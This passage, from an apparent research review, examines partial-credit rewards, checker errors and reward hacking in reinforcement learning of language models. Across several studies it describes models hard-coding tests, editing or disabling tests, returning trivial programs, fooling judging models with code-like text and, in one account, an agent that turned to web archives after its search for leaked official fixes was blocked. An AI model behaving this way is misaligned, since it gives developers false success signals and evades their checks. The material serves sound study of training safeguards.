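| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit did not give the models a lasting advantage. Compared with all-or-nothing training, pass@1 hardly changed in three of the four pairs of models and was 2.2 points lower in the other. Pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries, was about two points lower in all four. In the main setting, 15 test problems were solved only by the all-or-nothing model and 8 only by the partial-credit model. Chance could easily produce that split, but a small real decline is more likely because pass@16 fell in every pair.

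The early lead was also weaker under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO enlarges small differences between partly correct programs when few programs pass fully, because it divides by the standard deviation.

Two refinements did no better in the main setting. Giving harder tests more weight produced 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16. Scoring the first 256 steps by the share of tests passed, then switching to all-or-nothing scoring, produced 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as all-or-nothing scoring from the start.

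### Why denser scores did not help

Partial scores were common. Among groups whose scores were not all equal, 77.5% had at least three different scores, and 47.2% of rollouts scored between zero and one. So Li and colleagues looked at which direction these scores pushed the model.

They took an early version of the model and 392 problems on which all 16 rollouts in its group had failed. For each problem, they got a correct program from a stronger model. They then applied one small GRPO update and measured whether the correct program had become more likely. With partial credit alone, its probability barely changed. When they added a reworded version of the correct program to the group, the probability rose noticeably. In 20 of the groups, they also examined single rollouts. Some made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely, so the effects largely cancelled.

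In one example, the task is to find, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the numbers together, which creates enormous numbers, and then divided. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program was closer to a workable method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests, so partial credit reinforced the first program at the expense of the second.

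To find out how common this is, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one and sort the failures into near misses and dead ends. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best-scoring dead end passed more tests than the best-scoring near miss. In 225 of all 392 problems (57.4%), training would have reinforced at least one dead end while discouraging at least one near miss.

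The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge and fell as low as 21.5% with stricter instructions or with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The share of problems on which a dead end ranked first was steadier, between 28.8% and 37.4%. The update experiment tracks only one correct program per problem, so it could miss an update that makes a different correct solution more likely. Adding a reworded copy of the tracked program to the group was also almost certain to make the original more likely. The explanation is plausible and fits the training results, but the evidence does not prove that conflicting updates caused them. The problems were short Python puzzles, and an agent repairing a large codebase may produce a different mix of near misses and dead ends.

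### Paid for programs that merely run

A reward based on the share of tests passed requires at least some correct output. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave partial credit without requiring any when they trained Qwen3 4B to write Lua. A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. This was reasonable because a model that barely knows a language must first learn to write programs that run.

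The model learned to collect the 0.2 partial credit. Its reward from partial credit rose faster than its reward from full passes, and it often called its answer a "draft" and submitted a program unrelated to the problem, such as one that only printed "0". On held-out contest problems, the two runs with partial credit solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for the all-or-nothing model. On a second benchmark they scored 18.6% and 20.2% against 23.0%, but that gap is weaker evidence because two other all-or-nothing runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%. When the researchers also tried rewarding programs that passed only the tests shown in the problem statement, the models tended to hard-code those tests.

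Partial credit can reward a trivial program more than an honest attempt. In a made-up example, a pass earns 1, a program that runs but gives a wrong answer earns 0.2, and a crash earns nothing. If an honest attempt passes 5% of the time, gives a wrong answer 45% of the time and otherwise crashes, it earns 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.14 on average. A program that only prints "0" earns 0.2 every time. Lowering the partial reward to 0.05 reverses the order, with the honest attempt earning about 0.07 and the trivial program 0.05.

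With GRPO, even a tiny partial reward can strongly reinforce a worthless program. If two rollouts in a group of eight earn 0.2 and the other six earn nothing, the two each get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had fully passed. Rewards of 0.05 or 0.001 would give the same result, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. But if one rollout fully passes, three earn 0.2 and four earn nothing, the mean is 0.2, so the three partial passes get an advantage of zero. Partial credit therefore reinforces worthless programs most in groups without a full pass, which are the groups it was supposed to help.

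### Finer scores from a judging model

Some experiments with denser rewards have had better results. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use a language model as judge but do not simply take the score it writes down. They read off the probability that the model assigns to each possible score and compute the average:

R = Σ p(v) × φ(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of score v, and φ(v) is its numerical value. A judge that assigns 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5 gives a score of 4.4. The method uses 20 score levels and averages over repeated readings and, for coding agents, over separate criteria.

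The finer scores break ties, though not always correctly. In one pair of attempts to speed up a database query, only one attempt was correct. A conventional five-point judge scored the correct attempt higher in 12 of 100 readings and tied the two in the other 88. The 20-level average scored the correct attempt higher in 77 readings and the wrong one higher in 23. A training algorithm that gets no signal from ties would therefore get much more signal from the finer scores, but some of it favors the wrong attempt.

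Kwok and colleagues tested the scores as training rewards in two settings. In a simulated robot task involving ketchup, a judge estimated progress from ten images of each rollout. The robot needed about 1.8 times fewer practice steps to reach a given success rate, and it finished at 76% success instead of 69%, averaged over five runs. On mathematics problems, they used GRPO and added a judge's comparison of the written reasoning to the reward for a correct answer, with a weight of 0.1. This reduced training steps by about 10%, averaged over three runs. Both gains are in measured success, so the models did not merely learn to raise the judge's scores. But the figures count only practice or training steps and leave out the cost of running the judge.

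The larger gain comes from a single robot task, where by default only successful rollouts received the extra reward. This restriction may matter a good deal, because the bonus does not have the form that Ng, Harada and Russell require. It adds the current level of progress at each step, not the change in level, so without the restriction an agent could keep collecting reward by lingering near the goal. Since failed rollouts receive no bonus, it does not help the agent tell one failure from another, but it does help show which parts of a successful rollout mattered.

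It is less clear whether the method would work for agents at a terminal. Kwok and colleagues offer as evidence that the judge tracks progress the correlation between its scores and the number of steps taken. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, this correlation was 0.85 for successful rollouts and 0.77 for failed ones. The scores therefore rose almost as steadily in failed rollouts, and a judge that only counted steps would have a correlation of 1. The researchers have not yet used the judge's rewards to train agents on multi-step tasks of this kind.

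### Squaring the credit

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, obtained clear gains from partial credit on contest programming, where Li and colleagues found none. Their checker runs the tests in order and stops at the first failure. If a program passes k of T tests before that point, it earns

R = (k / T)²

With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01 to the reward, while passing the tenth adds 0.19. The study trained the same model, Qwen3-4B-2507, with three rewards and averaged each score over 16 evaluation runs on two editions of LiveCodeBench, a contest-programming benchmark.

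| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| All-or-nothing | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Linear, k / T | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Squared, (k / T)² | 70.4% | 61.6% |

Squaring the fraction of tests passed makes it less attractive to settle for an incomplete solution. The agent that always passes two of three tests now earns 0.44, less than the 0.60 earned by the agent that passes everything 60% of the time. An agent that always stops at nine tests out of ten would still earn 0.81, so squaring reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Squaring also leaves the order of failed programs unchanged, so a near miss still scores below a dead end that passed more tests.

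Counting only the tests passed before the first failure changes how programs rank. A program that fails only the first of ten tests scores 0, whereas it would score 0.9 if the score were the share of tests passed. This makes it harder to gain credit from scattered easy tests, but the score then depends on the order of the tests.

Unlike in the earlier study, training with all-or-nothing scoring achieved almost nothing. Fu and colleagues used groups of eight, half the size of Li and colleagues' groups, so more groups would have contained no success. About half of Fu and colleagues' training prompts also asked the model to improve one of its own earlier programs. Some of these prompts included a wrong program without identifying the error, and the researchers note that successful corrections were rare. Partial credit had more to contribute here than in a setting where the model was already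 learning from full passes. The models and exact scoring rules also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference was decisive.

### When a denser signal is worth using

The experiments support using denser signals when the intermediate score tracks progress towards full success and an agent cannot benefit from earning that score alone. A developer can check both conditions before training. To check the first, a reviewer with a correct solution can take a sample of failed rollouts, separate those that nearly succeeded from those whose approach could not work, and compare their scores. To check the second, the developer can score a few worthless submissions, such as an empty program or a fixed answer. The 0.2 reward for Lua programs would have failed this second check, as would the shop's three tests, where two hard-coded dates earn two thirds of the credit.

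If a signal fails either check, the developer can still get more from the rollouts by choosing easier tasks, using larger groups or putting advice in the prompt, as Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues did for Fortran. Partial credit may still help temporarily, early in training. In the one experiment Li and colleagues ran on dropping it partway through training, early partial credit did no lasting harm but did not improve the final model.

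## How many checker errors can training tolerate?

A pass/fail checker gives no credit for half-finished work, but its verdicts can still be wrong. Researchers have trained models successfully on rewards that were wrong for 40% of the questions, but they have also ruined models with checkers that made very few errors when training began. The main difference is whether the model can learn to cause the errors.

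### Random errors

The online shop's checker accepts 90% of correct repairs and 25% of wrong ones. The difference between these rates, called Youden's index or J, is 0.65. A perfect checker has a J of 1. At J = 0, correct and wrong work pass equally often, so the verdict gives no information about whether the work is correct. When J is negative, wrong work passes more often than correct work.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J means for training with GRPO when errors are random. Let p be the share of wrong attempts on a task, a the rate at which the checker accepts correct attempts and b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, so J = a − b. The average score is

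m = a(1 − p) + bp = a − Jp

GRPO compares each score with this average. Correct attempts score a on average, which is Jp above m. Wrong attempts score b, which is J(1 − p) below m. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, s = √(m(1 − m)), so the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts is

[Jp + J(1 − p)] / s = J / s

In the shop's 100 rollouts, p is 0.6, m is 0.51 and s is about 0.50. Correct repairs get an average advantage of +0.78 and wrong ones get −0.52, a gap of 1.30.

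To turn advantages into behaviour, Rad and colleagues describe the model's tendency to fail by one adjustable number z, with p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Each wrong attempt moves z up by (1 − p) times its advantage, and each correct attempt moves it down by p times its advantage. Wrong attempts make up a share p of the total, so the average change in z is −p(1 − p)J/s. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

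dp/dt = −η × (J / s) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate and t is training time. Every factor except J is positive, so the share of wrong attempts shrinks if J is above zero, stays the same if J is zero and grows if J is below zero.

Under this equation, every checker with a positive J eventually brings p to zero, though a lower J makes it take longer. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. That is right when about half the attempts are wrong, but the delay grows as the model improves. Once only 5% of attempts are wrong, learning with a J of 0.5 and equal false positive and false negative rates is about four times slower than with a perfect checker. By then a perfect checker gives almost every attempt the same score, so s is small and GRPO magnifies the few remaining differences. A noisy checker's mistakes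 keep s large, which weakens this effect.

To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps and randomly flipped some of the test verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 other problems. The table gives the averages of five runs per setting.

| J | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
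| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. The runs stopped while the noisy settings were still behind, so they don't show that noisy training reaches the same final accuracy. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, p settles at a level that depends on J, so a worse checker can permanently lower accuracy.

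The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more damage than false negatives. The start of training offers a better explanation for this than the end. A checker that rejects 70% of correct work and accepts no wrong work passes very few attempts, so s is small and each pass counts for more. At the model's starting accuracy, Rad and colleagues' equation makes learning 2.3 times as fast with these false negatives as with the equivalent false positives, although groups of only eight rollouts would reduce the difference. Rad and colleagues instead link the damage to how quickly the last errors disappear, but under their equation those errors disappear faster with a checker that never rejects correct work, so false positives should do less damage at that stage.

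### One exploit that always passes

The equation treats all wrong attempts alike. In this constructed example, an agent has three behaviours. Honest work does the task and passes 90% of the time, ordinary failures pass 5% of the time, and an exploit always passes. The agent starts with 30% honest work, 69% ordinary failures and 1% exploits. The checker accepts

(0.69 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1) / 0.70 ≈ 6.4%

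of the wrong attempts, so J is about 0.84, well above the shop's 0.65.

A simple model of learning is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a behaviour spreads if it does better than average:

dx/dt = x × (f − average f)

Here x is the behaviour's share and f is its pass rate. Each share is proportional to its starting value times e^(ft), so the ratio of exploits to honest work is (0.01 / 0.30) × e^(0.1t). This ratio reaches 1 when t = 10 × ln 30, or about 34 time units.

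| Time | Honest work | Ordinary failures | Exploits | Pass rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 31% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 82% | 15% | 4% | 78% | 0.66 |
| 6.7 | 93% | 1% | 6% | 90% | 0.00 |
| 20 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 92% | −0.10 |
| 34 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 95% | −0.10 |
| 60 | 7% | 0% | 93% | 99% | −0.10 |

Training looks like a success at first, as the share of honest work triples. Once the ordinary failures have gone, only honest work and an exploit that passes slightly more often are left. J falls below zero, even though the checker hasn't changed, because exploits now make up nearly all the wrong attempts. The sign of J still shows whether the share of honest work is rising or falling at any moment, and that share peaks exactly when J reaches zero. But it is a mistake to measure J before training and assume it will stay the same. The pass rate can't be used to detect the decline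 in honest work, because it rises throughout.

The exploit takes over because the checker accepts it more often than honest work. If the checker accepted all honest work, exploits would stay at one for every 30 honest attempts, or about 3% of the total. If it accepted exploits only 80% of the time, they would eventually die out. False negatives can therefore determine whether an exploit takes over, even though they look harmless on their own.

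Rare behaviours grow more slowly under the softmax policy gradient that Rad and colleagues use for GRPO than they do in the replicator model. Each behaviour has its own parameter, which training changes in proportion to how often the model samples that behaviour. A rare exploit appears in few rollouts, so it gets little reinforcement even if all of them pass. In the constructed example, honest work initially grows three times as fast as the exploit, each measured relative to its own size. By the time honest work reaches 90% of attempts, the exploit has shrunk to about 0.7%, compared with 4.6% in the replicator model. The exploit would then need more than 10,000 time units to overtake honest work.

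The starting frequency matters far less in the replicator model, where an exploit that begins at 0.01% instead of 1% still overtakes honest work after 80 time units. The training algorithm partly determines which model is closer to real training. Rad and colleagues show that the replicator equation describes training in which a KL penalty limits how far each update moves the policy.

Neither model allows for the fact that a language model's behaviours share the same parameters, so reinforcing one can strengthen another. Moya and colleagues include this effect and derive a condition for accepted errors to make up a growing share of all accepted attempts:

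leakage + q × D > 0

Here q is the current share of accepted attempts that are wrong. D, which is never negative, measures how much the parameter changes that favour accepted errors differ from those that favour correct work. Leakage is positive if the changes that favour correct over rejected work also favour accepted errors over correct work. Negative leakage can hold accepted errors back, but it must be more negative to do so when q is large.

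Their simulations have no false negatives, but the starting value of q still determines the outcome. Correctness improved when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell from the start when q started at 50%.

They found the same danger when they trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Before GRPO, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepted and 40% answers that it rejected. If the model reproduced that mixture, J was about 0.57 when GRPO began. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

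### Which exploit grows first

Experiments with real judging models confirm that starting frequency matters. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a judging model as the only source of reward. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematics in them, such as stray punctuation or a bare claim to be correct. The untrained model gave answers like these in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce 14 kinds of empty answer at chosen low rates.

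For each kind, they calculated an "exposure" before training:

exposure = rollouts per step × how often the model produces it × how often the judge accepts it

At least one kind of empty answer took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the kind the judge accepted most often in only six. Three comparison runs without the added empty answers showed no exploitation in 300 steps, even though they used the main judge that was easiest to fool.

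Exploits also took hold more often on hard problems. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, an exploit took hold only on the hard problems in seven pairs and only on the easy problems in none. Early in training, the judges in these runs accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. GRPO gives a pass more advantage when passes are rarer, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems.

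In several runs, an exploit that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one, much as the exploit in the constructed example overtakes honest work. Lyu and colleagues could therefore predict which exploit would appear first but not which would eventually dominate. They tested only one small model and had to add the exploits themselves.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) examined systematic errors more closely in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used arithmetic problems that a program can check perfectly and planted faults in the checker. Some faults were random, while others depended on a trigger, such as a particular word or format. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that two models solved in a single attempt after training.

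| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
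| Accepts any answer containing a programming language's name | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3-7B ended 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Rejecting a common format did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid it. Even rejecting every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo misled the language detector.

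Accepting nearly correct answers made training plateau. By about step 50 almost every rollout passed, so the rollouts in each group no longer differed in ways the model could learn from. Accepting answers that contained the polite opening word had a similar effect, because the model added the word to otherwise sensible working. But when the checker accepted answers that contained the programming language's name, the model learned to write code, make up its output and answer with that. Training reinforced this until the model could solve almost no problems.

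To predict which of these outcomes a trigger will produce, Egashira and colleagues define its *conditional advantage*. They compute each rollout's advantage with a perfect checker and average it over the rollouts that contain the trigger. A positive value means that these answers are better than average, so rewarding the trigger also tends to reward correct work. They then trained OLMo3-7B separately with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers. Four of their examples show the pattern:

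| Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Final score under a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Training reached a score of about 0.9 when the checker had no fault. With either of the two phrases associated with good answers, the score plateaued. Of the two phrases associated with bad answers, the more common one destroyed the model's performance. The model stopped using the rarer one and gave correct answers without it.

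Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as conditional advantage times initial frequency. This product is the average push per rollout that a perfect checker would give the phrase at the start of training. A strongly negative product means that the model often does something harmful that the faulty checker will reward. But the damage can't be calculated from the product alone. In the table, the first phrase has the largest product in absolute terms, about 0.033, but did far less damage than the last, whose product is about −0.017.

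An overall error rate predicts even less. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearly correct answers that the checker accepted, keeping only those above or only those below the true value. This gave the checker fewer false positives at the start of training, but the models ended up worse, probably because training now pushed their answers consistently in one direction.

How reliably an exploit passes also matters, as in the constructed example. When the programming language's name triggered acceptance only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen moved toward collapse at first, but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the fault. An instruction-tuned version of an older Qwen model never produced the language's name during training, so the fault had no effect on it.

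Using a perfect checker on some steps helped, but how often it was needed depended on the fault. Using it on every tenth step mostly removed the plateaus, while preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most of these runs, the model kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

### Weak tests that did little harm

Experiments with planted faults show what can happen, but not how often gaps in ordinary tests cause it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two otherwise identical training setups on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public collection of programming problems. One setup rewarded the model for passing the original tests, about three per task, while the other used only a newer set of about 105 per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps, five times with each set, and preregistered the main comparison, fixing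 the analysis and the threshold for success before seeing the data.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On 292 held-out tasks, which Zhang always scored with the larger test sets, the model trained on strong tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the model trained on weak tests. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set.

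Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives, meaning rollouts that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, and confirmed that 47.6% contained real bugs. The uncertainty range is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the cases cluster in particular tasks. Other false positives failed because of faults in the stronger tests, invalid test inputs or time limits. In two other model families, the shares with real bugs were 45% and 63%.

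Zhang also found that these rewarded errors did not become more common during training. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so training could have reinforced wrong code. But the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and in the largest set of related bugs all 55 programs were different. The weak tests seem to have rewarded many separate mistakes rather than one trick the model could apply to other tasks. A sample of the untrained model's programs also predicted which tasks would produce the false positives, so tests can be audited before training.

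Zhang repeated the training for 800 steps with the other two model families and again found no growth, though the data for one family were too limited to rule out a moderate increase.

The result is only partly reassuring. Both training setups improved held-out performance by about two points on average, but the data are also consistent with a loss of 0.75 points, more than a third of that gain. On held-out tasks with especially weak original tests, the model trained on weak tests scored 1.6 points lower, but Zhang did not preregister this comparison and found the opposite in one of the other model families. The study shows that these gaps caused little average harm to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but it would have missed an effect that only appears with longer training or a more capable model.

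### Why some studies call noise harmless

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reaches a conclusion that seems to conflict with a model falling to 0.6%. Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey attributes most such conflicts to the kind of error. Across the 58 studies, random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Errors tied to particular tasks, which the model cannot trigger elsewhere, reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect. Zhang's weak tests belong to this last group.

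The studies that find noise harmless mostly flip verdicts at random. In one by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, and to 75.9% with correct rewards. A 40% flip rate gives a J of 0.2, so Rad and colleagues would predict that the model learns. At 50%, where J is zero, it did not learn.

The effect of checker errors can depend on whether they reverse whole groups of verdicts or individual ones. In Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's experiments, reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. A likely reason is that reversing a group of failures turns it into a group of passes, and a group with identical verdicts provides no learning signal in GRPO. Reversing a single verdict in a group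 of eight failures gives one wrong attempt an advantage of +2.65.

According to the same study, the errors of judging models are neither uniform nor independent. In its tests with real judging models, training with a 4-billion-parameter judge levelled off at a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter judge. The study's title therefore describes the results with random errors better than those with the smaller judge.

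Zhu and Kang, whom the survey cites for the claim that noisy data is destructive, tested a different kind of error by replacing correct answers in the answer key with wrong ones that the model itself tended to give. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These losses are steady and far short of a collapse, which fits with errors that reward one wrong answer per question and offer no general exploit.

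The damage depends on more than the kind of error. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. El Mansouri and colleagues also flipped rewards at random, and the losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Their study used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, both of which can turn a delay into a lasting loss. It also left out a common safeguard that limits the size of updates.

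Some apparent successes may have little to do with the checker. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One proposed explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark's problems before, since it could complete more than half of them from the first 60% of the text. With random rewards, other models gained little or got worse. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the tolerance for noise they found may not carry over to other model families.

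### From short answers to agents

Most of these experiments used models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues saw the same delay, plateau and collapse in a 32-billion-parameter model, but trained it for only 250 steps. The tasks were much simpler than repairing a codebase. The models usually gave one short answer or program, so they could not search the environment for a weakness in the checker. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how checker errors affect the training of agents on long tasks. The agent that learned to overwhelm its judge during the development of Gaia2 shows that the problem occurs, but not how often or under what conditions.

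More capable agents could be either more or less vulnerable to reward hacking. An agent that can read files and plan may find an exploit by looking for it, so it could use the exploit more often early in training than small models, which had to find it by chance. But an agent that usually succeeds honestly has less to gain from an exploit, as on Lyu and colleagues' easy problems. Trouble is most likely with an agent that is good at finding exploits but still fails most of its assigned tasks, and none of these experiments trained one.

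## How do agents pick up checker exploits during training, and what follows?

Lyu and colleagues had to plant exploits in their model, but in ordinary training models pick them up without anyone intending it. Some exploits come from the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning, and others from gaps it finds in its environment. A model that has learned to exploit one checker often tries to exploit others. In some experiments, it also becomes deceptive or obstructive in situations unrelated to checkers.

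### An arithmetic game with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) uses a task small enough to measure true success exactly. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals the target. One file holds the problem and another holds the test. The model returns both, so it can alter either. Training rewards the model when the returned test passes (the "proxy reward"). The researchers also check the expression against the original problem, but they don't use this "true reward" in training. A wrong answer can pass only if the model changed one of the files, so every false positive in this task is an exploit.

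Eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained with GRPO. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six got better at the arithmetic. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up hacking in about 60% of its attempts, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

Many developers first have a model imitate the work of a stronger one, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. When Khalifa and colleagues added this stage, their model went on to hack far more. For it to imitate, they had OpenAI's o4-mini attempt about 16,000 problems and kept the 15,599 attempts that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks. o4-mini sometimes disabled the test when it could not find a solution, although nobody had asked it to cheat.

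After imitating these hacked examples, the models still hacked in almost none of their attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to between 80% and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and to over 96% in the final evaluation, while their true success fell. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. In a control run of the same training without the hacked examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly.

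The bad examples got into the data because the researchers followed common practice and kept only the attempts that passed the checker. This removes failures but keeps every false positive, so false positives can make up a larger share of the data after filtering. For example, if a teacher model solves 20% of a set of hard problems, hacks 1% and fails the rest, hacks make up 1% of its attempts but almost 5% of the filtered data. The effect was tiny here because o4-mini rarely failed, but a developer who collects examples on tasks at the edge of the teacher's ability should expect a larger one. Those are also the tasks on which o4-mini tended to cheat.

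The researchers next fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. In all three small models they tested, hacking began latest with the 5% mixture. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time with all three mixtures. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off at about 19% and 40% with the 5% mixture, and at 45% to 52% with the others.

This comparison rules out data set size as the explanation, but it can't separate the effect of the number of hacked examples from that of their share, because the two rise together. The Llama results suggest the share matters more. Llama-3.2-3B hacked in under 20% of attempts after training on 15,599 examples that included nearly 200 hacks, and in about 80% after training on 2,000 that included 100. The larger set also contained more honest solutions, which may have made the model less likely to hack.

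Countdown-Code makes hacking unusually easy. The prompt states that the model will earn a reward only if the test passes and requires it to return both files, and the model can carry out the exploit in a single response. Coding agents in real training have to do more work to find an exploit.

### Agents that look up the repair

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found an exploit of this kind after a reinforcement learning run for its Laguna M.1 model gained about 20 points over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. Its score of about 64% would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) explains that the team suspected reward hacking because the model had not made a similar jump on other benchmarks.

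The team soon found the cause. Each task came with a copy of the project's history that still included later versions, and the agent had searched them for the official fix. Poolside removed the later versions, but a review of individual attempts showed that the agent also looked for the fix on the project's public code site. When the team tried blocking that site, the agent turned to web archives and collections of published software. Some of these searches failed. Cutting off the internet would have stopped them all, but many benchmark tasks need internet access. An explicit instruction not to copy solutions reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

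Adams and colleagues do not report how many of the 20 points remained after the first fix, so the run's real progress is unknown. They also describe a hard-to-classify case in which an agent found a published program that solves a problem similar to its task and drew on it, as a human engineer might.

Other teams have seen their agents copy solutions during training. *LEGO-RL* (2026) gives rates from before its developers added defences:

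| Behaviour | Incidence |
|---|---|
| Agent reads the project's history | 4.6–20.5% |
| Agent edits test files | 2.4–19.4% |
| Agent downloads the reference repair | 1.9% |
| Checker itself applies the reference repair | 2.5% |

The last row shows a fault in the environment. If the checker installs the correct repair before running the tests, an agent can pass regardless of what it did, and training reinforces behaviour that had no effect on the result.

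*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes agents that took the original code from the project's history or from the web, and *Maco-RL* (2026) adds a third source, copies left over from building the software. Closing known leaks does not necessarily stop agents from finding others. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that passing could still depend on shortcuts after its developers had cleaned the project histories and cut network access for tasks that did not need it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports many ways to exploit its environments that its developers had not seen the model use in training.

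Rewarding an agent for copied repairs teaches it to look for an existing repair instead of working one out, so it will find nothing to copy when someone later gives it a bug that nobody has fixed.

### Answers that only satisfy the checker

The Gaia2 agents had no leaked answer to copy, but they learned to exploit the judging model in search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts. As training went on, they filled this message with increasingly complex code-like text. In the example that *Gaia2* prints, the judge accepted a message with no meaningful information. The benchmark's checker matched human labels on 98% of 450 rollouts, but those rollouts came from various models attempting the benchmark, not from an agent that had learned to exploit the checker.

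In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) isolate the checker's role more cleanly. Their puzzles describe eastbound and westbound trains and ask for a rule that explains the difference, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker applies the rule to the listed trains and compares the results with their actual directions. An answer that just names the eastbound trains also passes, although it explains nothing. To catch such answers, the researchers rename every train and car and check the same answer again, because a rule about red cars still works after the renaming and a list of the old names doesn't.

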